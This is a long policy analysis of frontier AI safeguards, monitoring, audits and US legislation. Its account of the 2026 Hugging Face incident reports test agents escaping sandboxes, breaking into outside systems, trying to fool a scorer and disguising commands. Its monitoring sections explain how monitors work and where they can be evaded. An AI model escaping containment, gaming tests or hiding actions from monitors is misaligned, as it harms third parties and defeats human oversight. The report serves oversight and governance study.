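Developers usually start by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Users can sometimes defeat this with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers anyway, so developers also add classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) describes on its policy page a design in which one set of classifiers scores an answer while the model is still writing it. A slower set reviews conversations afterwards, and staff patch the jailbreaks it finds. These filters work best against someone who openly asks for help with a weapon, and less well against someone who splits the project into questions that each look harmless. They can also block legitimate scientists.

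A developer can also restrict who uses the model. Attackers and defenders may ask a model that can hack for the same thing, such as a software flaw. A filter that reads only the request cannot tell them apart, but a check on the customer might. Before relaxing its standard filters for a partner, Anthropic considers how trustworthy the partner is and how beneficial its work would be. Vetting doesn't stop a criminal who steals a vetted customer's password, and it may favor large organizations that can easily prove who they are.

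Filters and vetting work only while the developer controls the model, so a thief who copies the weights escapes both. In a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack model weights and defined five security levels (SL) by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker that the defenses should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
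| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | State hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

Companies don't aim for the highest level with every model. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to stop. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that large numbers of people are more likely to get an unguarded model through a shared jailbreak than through theft. SL5 may also be unachievable for now. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy, claims that it is, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. Even perfect protection of the weights would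 not protect what employees know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can give away some of the methods behind a better model.

Other safeguards protect against the model's own actions. Developers train and test AI agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's code can reach. A sandbox can contain bad behavior that nobody predicted, but an agent skilled at finding software flaws may find one that lets it escape. Isolation also becomes less practical after release, because an agent that works for customers may need access to their files and the internet.

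Developers then rely more on monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system in which simple detectors look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer reads the reasoning and actions behind whatever they flag, plus a random 5 percent of the rest. A second AI investigates anything the reviewer finds suspicious and can call in a person. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The main weakness is that reviewers depend heavily on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that a model is harder to monitor if it doesn't write down its intention to cheat.

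An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Stopping a model limits further damage but can't undo what an agent has already copied or sent.

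Publishing a model's weights removes most of these protections, because they depend on the developer controlling the model. The model will still refuse harmful requests at first, as it was trained to, but users can remove that behavior with further training. In the earlier example of novices who attack computer networks, a developer that publishes the weights should assume that the number of added attacks will rise from 4 a year back to about 40. Publication also has benefits, such as letting outside researchers study the model closely, but whether it is acceptable depends mostly on what people could do with the model if it had no safeguards.

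### How much protection layers add

Developers combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a model has a filter on requests, a filter on answers and a later review, and each misses 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1 attack in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if every attack that beats the first safeguard also beats the other two, the second and third add nothing, and 100 in 1,000 get through.

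Even a small shared weakness lets many more attacks through. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 attacks use a disguise that fools all three safeguards, and the failures are otherwise independent. Each safeguard still misses 100 attacks in total, so it misses 90 of the remaining 990, or about 9 percent. On average, fewer than one of those 990 attacks gets past all three, so about 11 attacks succeed overall, 10 of them because of the disguise.

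A tester who tried each safeguard separately would find the same 10 percent in all of these cases. The developer has to attack the safeguards together to tell the cases apart. Safeguards of different kinds are more likely to fail independently, since wording that gets past two text filters won't get a stranger through an identity check.

The number of attempts matters too. An attacker with a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Closing accounts after a few violations may therefore help more than adding a fourth filter.

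### Safeguards fixed in advance

No set of safeguards stops everything, so someone has to decide how much is enough. One approach is to specify in advance which safeguards are required at each level of capability, as Anthropic did in the early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* specifies when safeguards are required, but only requires that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

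Outsiders can check a fixed list of safeguards fairly easily, and a company can't quietly shorten it just before a launch. But the list may be wrong by the time a model reaches the threshold, and Anthropic now considers lists for future models "overly rigid". Williams and Freund report that expensive safeguards also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

The threshold itself can be hard to define. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for standards that all developers would share. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist,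 Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

### A reasoned safety case

Another approach is to make the developer argue that the risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. In the three-filter example, a fixed list would only require the company to install the filters. With a safety case, the company would have to argue, with evidence, that few attacks beat all three, and a reviewer could then challenge the claim that the filters fail independently.

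OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before a model is finished. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover three subjects:

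- **Alignment:** the developer should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and should track whether it recognizes tests.
- **Containment:** the developer should repeatedly attack its own sandboxes to find gaps.
- **Monitoring:** the developer should watch agents live and keep records that nobody can alter.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

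Giving each manager a veto makes it harder for an enthusiastic research chief to overrule the head of safety. But the managers all work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November it reported that it had introduced safety cases in its own work.

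Anthropic's 2026 policy uses a similar test, asking for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It also expects that AI systems will eventually do much of the research behind such arguments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. It concludes that third parties should probably decide which arguments are adequate.

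### Comparison with competitors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, also made Anthropic's obligations depend partly on its rivals. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help experts make novel biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly SL4. Anthropic promises only to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones and apply them to more uses.

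The new version also dropped the earlier pledge to pause. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Otherwise, it may justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the decision relies heavily on that reasoning, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve it.

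Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and loses its own ability to do safety research. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar clause, under which, according to AiNews, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Every company can pass this test while the total risk stays high. Suppose four companies each offer a model that would raise the number of successful attacks by novices from 10 to 50 a year. If one withdraws its model, the novices use another, and the total stays at about 50. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing, even though together the models add 40 attacks. A rule that applied to all four would solve this, and both Anthropic and OpenAI want common standards. The FRONTIER Act would instead weigh a model's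 anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk.

Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, at first thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would copy it. They became more positive partly because a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain why it is proceeding.

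The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This is weaker than the old pledge because Anthropic can consider a pause and decide against it.

### What happened in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face began as a test that OpenAI ran, with reduced safeguards, to find out how well its models could hack. The main model was a research system that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI meant to keep the model's agents offline and separate from one another, but they found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. Some then broke into outside systems while looking for answers to the test.

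OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented this, but was not using them in the test. It had not applied the controls it uses for its public products, and it was not running its monitors of models' reasoning. It was relying mainly on isolation, and once one agent found a gap, that agent could share it with the others.

The human response was slow as well. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those messages were, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

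The incident also showed a weakness in how OpenAI had trained its models. None of them had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI now trains models to stop or ask for clarification when a task seems impossible.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the unused safeguards would have helped. When OpenAI added ChatGPT's instructions and controls, models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test fell more than 100-fold. The company also replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. But this was probably an easy test, since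 OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying the incident.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period does not include the warnings in May.

The monitoring had a more convincing test on 20 September, when isolation failed again and a model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the monitoring was working, and it flagged the incident within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

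Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July. They happened during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Misconfiguring a test is a more ordinary mistake than using a sandbox with an unknown flaw, and better filters on Anthropic's public products would not have prevented the breaches.

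Both companies also slowed some of their work during the year.

| When | What the company did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards | Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra |
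| From 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, with limits on its cyber capabilities | Astra had reached the Critical level |
| Late September | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | The escape of 20 September |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet its safety standards |
| Reported by 1 December | Anthropic delayed initial training of new frontier models by six weeks | Anthropic said the decision was independent of any security incidents |

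OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber capabilities. The company also required an alignment evaluation before more of its own staff could use the model. Limiting access this way gives defenders some time to use the model before criminals have similar tools, as long as the filters hold and nobody steals the weights.

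Restricting access was apparently not enough for GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. If so, the problem was the model's own behavior, which could have harmed trustworthy customers as much as anyone else.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Before restarting, it had its own agents attack the training environment, and they found flaws in almost every service still connected to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told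 METR and Redwood it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

These pauses and withheld releases are some of the best evidence that risk assessment can change what a company does. OpenAI accepted delays and costs because of what it found in its own tests. But it made the biggest changes after its agents had broken into other companies' systems. It also set its own conditions for restarting, and no law required an outsider to check whether it had met them.

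### Harm before release

All of these breaches happened during training or testing. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the model that was the main cause of the July incident, because OpenAI never planned to release it. SB 53 covers some internal risks but imposes no general duty to secure tests.

Testing is also when developers have the most reason to turn safeguards off, because a test with filters on shows only what the filters let through, which may be much less than the model can do. A law that required more testing before release could therefore increase the risk of a model escaping, unless the law also covered how developers isolate and monitor the tests.

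Company policies have had the same gap. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and only a model rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and European law, covers released models but covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The September proposal on safety cases applies to reinforcement learning but not to deployment inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI described a process that covers development, internal use and release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers.

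Stricter rules for training and testing also slow useful work. In August, many of OpenAI's Astra projects were waiting for secure environments. They included safety and alignment research, which OpenAI moved to the front of the queue.

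## Who checks the developer's own assessment?

When OpenAI resumed training in October, an outside checker could have asked whether the company had taken every step it said it would before restarting. Judging whether those steps made the training safe enough is harder.

### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its plan. Illinois's annual audits will mostly be compliance audits. An adequacy assessment determines whether the plan would keep the risk acceptably low if the company followed it perfectly. In the example of novices who attack computer networks, a compliance auditor would check that the developer installed the filter it promised and tested it on schedule. To assess adequacy, someone would have to attack the filter, estimate how many novices could get past it, and judge whether the extra attacks were acceptable.

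METR has examined whether some developers' safety arguments and safeguards are adequate. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating AI research and assessed whether the company's argument was sound. METR also reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A compliance auditor could have missed all of these vulnerabilities while confirming that OpenAI ran the monitoring it described.

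Both kinds of check have practical problems. A compliance auditor needs specific promises to check, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. An adequacy assessor needs a standard, and Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argues that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against what (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Adequacy reviews can also come late. METR published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November, after Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5.5.

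Four kinds of outsider could do this work, and each has different strengths.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Security clearance | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers, such as CAISI | Models that companies agree to submit | No income from the company, but exposed to political pressure | Available | CAISI has about $10 million a year |
| Paid auditors | Whatever the contract or the law provides | The company usually chooses and pays them | Not guaranteed | Big professional firms have staff, but few specialists in frontier AI |
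| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, documents and employees | The company invites them and agrees the terms | Not guaranteed | Teams of about six |
| After-the-fact investigators | Records of the incident that the company hands over | The company sets the scope, unless a law does | Not guaranteed | Three people for the Hugging Face attack |

### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm they hire and pay. The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an inaccurate auditor could lose its certification. But plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of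 taking the pollution readings, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they changed the system in four ways:

- **Assignment:** each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers picked at random.
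- **Central payment:** auditors received a flat fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- **Back-checks:** each reading had a 20 percent chance that an independent agency would repeat it without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

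Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6 percent. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditors working under both systems at the same time, so it did not come from using more honest firms.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction compared with the usual variation in the readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

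Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, though other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### Few clients and few auditors

Independence rules may not achieve much while the client still chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Under Illinois's independence rules, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. According to Keith, Utah lawmakers are considering how to avoid this conflict of interest.

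The usual remedy is to limit how much an auditor depends on any one client. Financial auditing rules typically treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. But even if one auditor served all six companies that signed the White House Accord, and all paid the same, each company would provide about 17 percent of the auditor's fees from that work. If three auditors shared the six companies equally, each client would provide half. Adding auditors gives the public more opinions to compare, but makes each auditor more dependent on each client. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that audit firms could also take on other kinds of clients.

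Central payment would deal with this directly, and a levy on a handful of rich companies would be easy to collect. The paper also considers payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, but it doesn't recommend a particular arrangement because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

The other parts of the Gujarat system are harder to copy. Random assignment works when auditors are interchangeable, but AI evaluators specialize. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks, while Apollo Research mostly looks for deception by models. A public body could still choose a suitable auditor for each company, so that companies couldn't choose their own.

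Back-checks would also have to change. With six audits a year, a 20 percent chance of repeating each one would produce about one back-check. Repeating a few tests from every audit would be more useful, using a saved copy of the same model so that an update didn't change the result. This would catch an auditor who invented a test score, but it would help less with judgments, such as whether a model can replace scarce biological experts. Two honest assessors might disagree about that, and nobody could quickly find out who was right.

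Gujarat had a legal pollution limit and a regulator that punished plants for exceeding it. More truthful AI audits would not have the same effect on developers if no law set a level of risk to compare the findings with.

### AVERI's levels of assurance

The most detailed scheme for AI audits comes from AVERI, an organization that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Brundage previously led policy research at OpenAI, and AVERI endorsed the bill that became Illinois's audit law. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he wrote with dozens of co-authors, sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a finding. An audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

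| Level | What the auditor can see | Time and rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, through queries, and some internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed systems, and practices that differ from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Parts of the systems' inner workings, unredacted safety cases, past incidents and staff | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
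| AAL-3, high | The inner workings of every model, and any process or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, and collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. AAL-3 auditors would follow major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. AAL-4 auditors would assume that the company may be trying to cheat. This level borrows from arms control, and the paper suggests that it might be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and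 China.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, with the caveat that heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

Higher levels are meant to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the system it examined but wrong about the company. For example, an auditor who examined only the public version of ChatGPT before the Hugging Face attack could have found no problems.

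The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest money is not the main obstacle. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold, and much less for the largest developers. Staff are scarcer. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. Several of the co-authors work for organizations that do such evaluations and so have an interest in more demand for audits, but their workforce estimate is also a reason not to require too much too soon.

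Companies worry that giving auditors deep access could expose their secrets, and auditors worry that companies will learn the test questions and train models to answer them. In a pilot that MINT Research describes, Google arranged for an evaluator to test a model without the company seeing the prompts. This protects the test, but an auditor would still need documents and interviews to learn how the company makes decisions.

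### Evaluators inside the companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the study. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a more permanent arrangement in which independent evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

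Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has far more staff than any nonprofit evaluator, but much like the auditors in Gujarat before the experiment, it is chosen and paid by the company it assesses.

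On 15 October, Anthropic announced a different arrangement with METR. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

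This access goes well beyond what an AAL-1 auditor would have, but it excludes model architecture, which rules out AAL-3. METR is the only evaluator that has it. Organizations at the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish them.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison exposes a weakness, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Even teams of six would be hard to provide at all six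 of the Accord's signatories, because that would take 36 people, and *Frontier AI Auditing* puts METR's entire staff at 21 to 50.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms for Apollo, which will have six people inside the company for four months. They will test four claims:

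- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims go beyond compliance, because they concern how the models behave and whether the safeguards would work.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In thezvi's view, the evaluators are a good choice, but the access falls short of what Altman promised because OpenAI provides selected resources based on each assessment's needs.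 OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whatever the reason for the firings, employees who are afraid to speak may not tell evaluators about problems that no document records.

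### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

The August report on the attack is the fullest public example of an outside investigation of an AI incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Two of the investigators worked for METR, and the third was a Redwood employee on contract to METR.

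The period OpenAI set for the investigators formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Redwood Research's version of the report lists seven agreed questions, on matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the security breach, how training had produced the behavior, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could therefore give an independent account of what the agents did, but could not say whether the company had made a repeat unlikely.

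They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They could not query the main model or search the company's systems themselves, but they interviewed nine researchers in some depth and could ask for more data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this sample, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 records, some of them duplicates, from a much simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

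To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. Other investigators could use the same method to check whether a company has handed over a representative sample.

In at least 7 percent of the records, an agent had disguised the command it was running. All the cases the investigators found were obvious, small-scale experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it.

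Because there was so much data, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze the records, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It produced more than a thousand pages, and they caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

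METR took no payment apart from the credits, but it still depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but they disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. Investigators who take no fee can therefore still be under pressure if the company can refuse access next time.

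METR has proposed broader investigations to trace misbehavior to its causes in training and assess whether the planned fixes would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence could take that time without needing repeated invitations from the developer.

### Clearances against speed

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said at a Washington event in November that outside testers cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances, MeriTalk reports. The argument is strongest for cyberattacks and weapons. An auditor without clearance cannot judge a model against the government's classified cyber test. Intelligence agencies may also know which attacks hostile states are planning, and so which model abilities matter most.

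*Frontier AI Auditing* argues instead that private organizations should do most audits, while public authorities accredit the auditors, set minimum standards and punish negligent work. It says most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as fast as the technology changes. Britain's better-funded AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, is a partial counterexample. The paper also warns against concentrating oversight in one institution.

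Gottheimer's bill would require the government to review a model before release, but the company could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That would protect developers from slow officials. With too few reviewers, though, a dangerous model could be released unchecked.

Only part of the work requires security clearances. An auditor doesn't need classified information to find out whether a company ignored an alert or left a test network connected to the internet, and the government could clear individual evaluators for the tests that involve secrets. The shortage of people is harder to solve because government and private evaluators come from the same pool of a few hundred specialists. Unless more people train for the work, a bigger government testing center would probably leave fewer evaluators to work inside the companies.

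## What would the bills before Congress require, and could the government stop a model?

Congress has never passed a law designed to let the government stop a dangerous model, and federal law sets no level of risk against which an assessor can judge a developer's safeguards. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create such a power and set such a level for catastrophic risk. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members from both parties, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that also covered subjects such as teacher training grants. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) explains that the sponsors split up the draft because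 a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

### Who would have to comply

The FRONTIER Act would apply to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers above either of two size thresholds would have extra duties. Both thresholds count revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

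| Developer | Size over 36 months | Duties | Maximum civil penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports | $1 million a day |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | The same, plus a framework, an annual compliance audit and registration | $1 million a day, or $10,000 a day for failing to register |
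| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | All of the above, plus a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) | $1 million a day |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies count as very large. It welcomes the lack of a revenue minimum for the basic duties, because the June draft's thresholds depended only on revenue and would have left a laboratory with billions from investors but no sales with no duties. The bill only partly fixes this, because a developer is large only if it passes both the revenue and spending tests. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on training but had no sales would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't need a framework or an audit.

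The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better training methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with a hundredth of the computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that company.

### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework on nine topics, most of which California's SB 53 also covers. The main difference is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days from enactment to write minimum requirements for these frameworks. Under state law, a company can publish a lax threshold and comply with it. The Under Secretary might be able to prevent that, but the bill doesn't specify how strict the requirements must be.

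The bill would require an annual audit of whether a developer follows its framework, much like the one in Illinois's act. Unlike that act, the bill has no whistleblower protections. It would ban false statements in particular filings, such as transparency reports and registration statements, while California's law bans any materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

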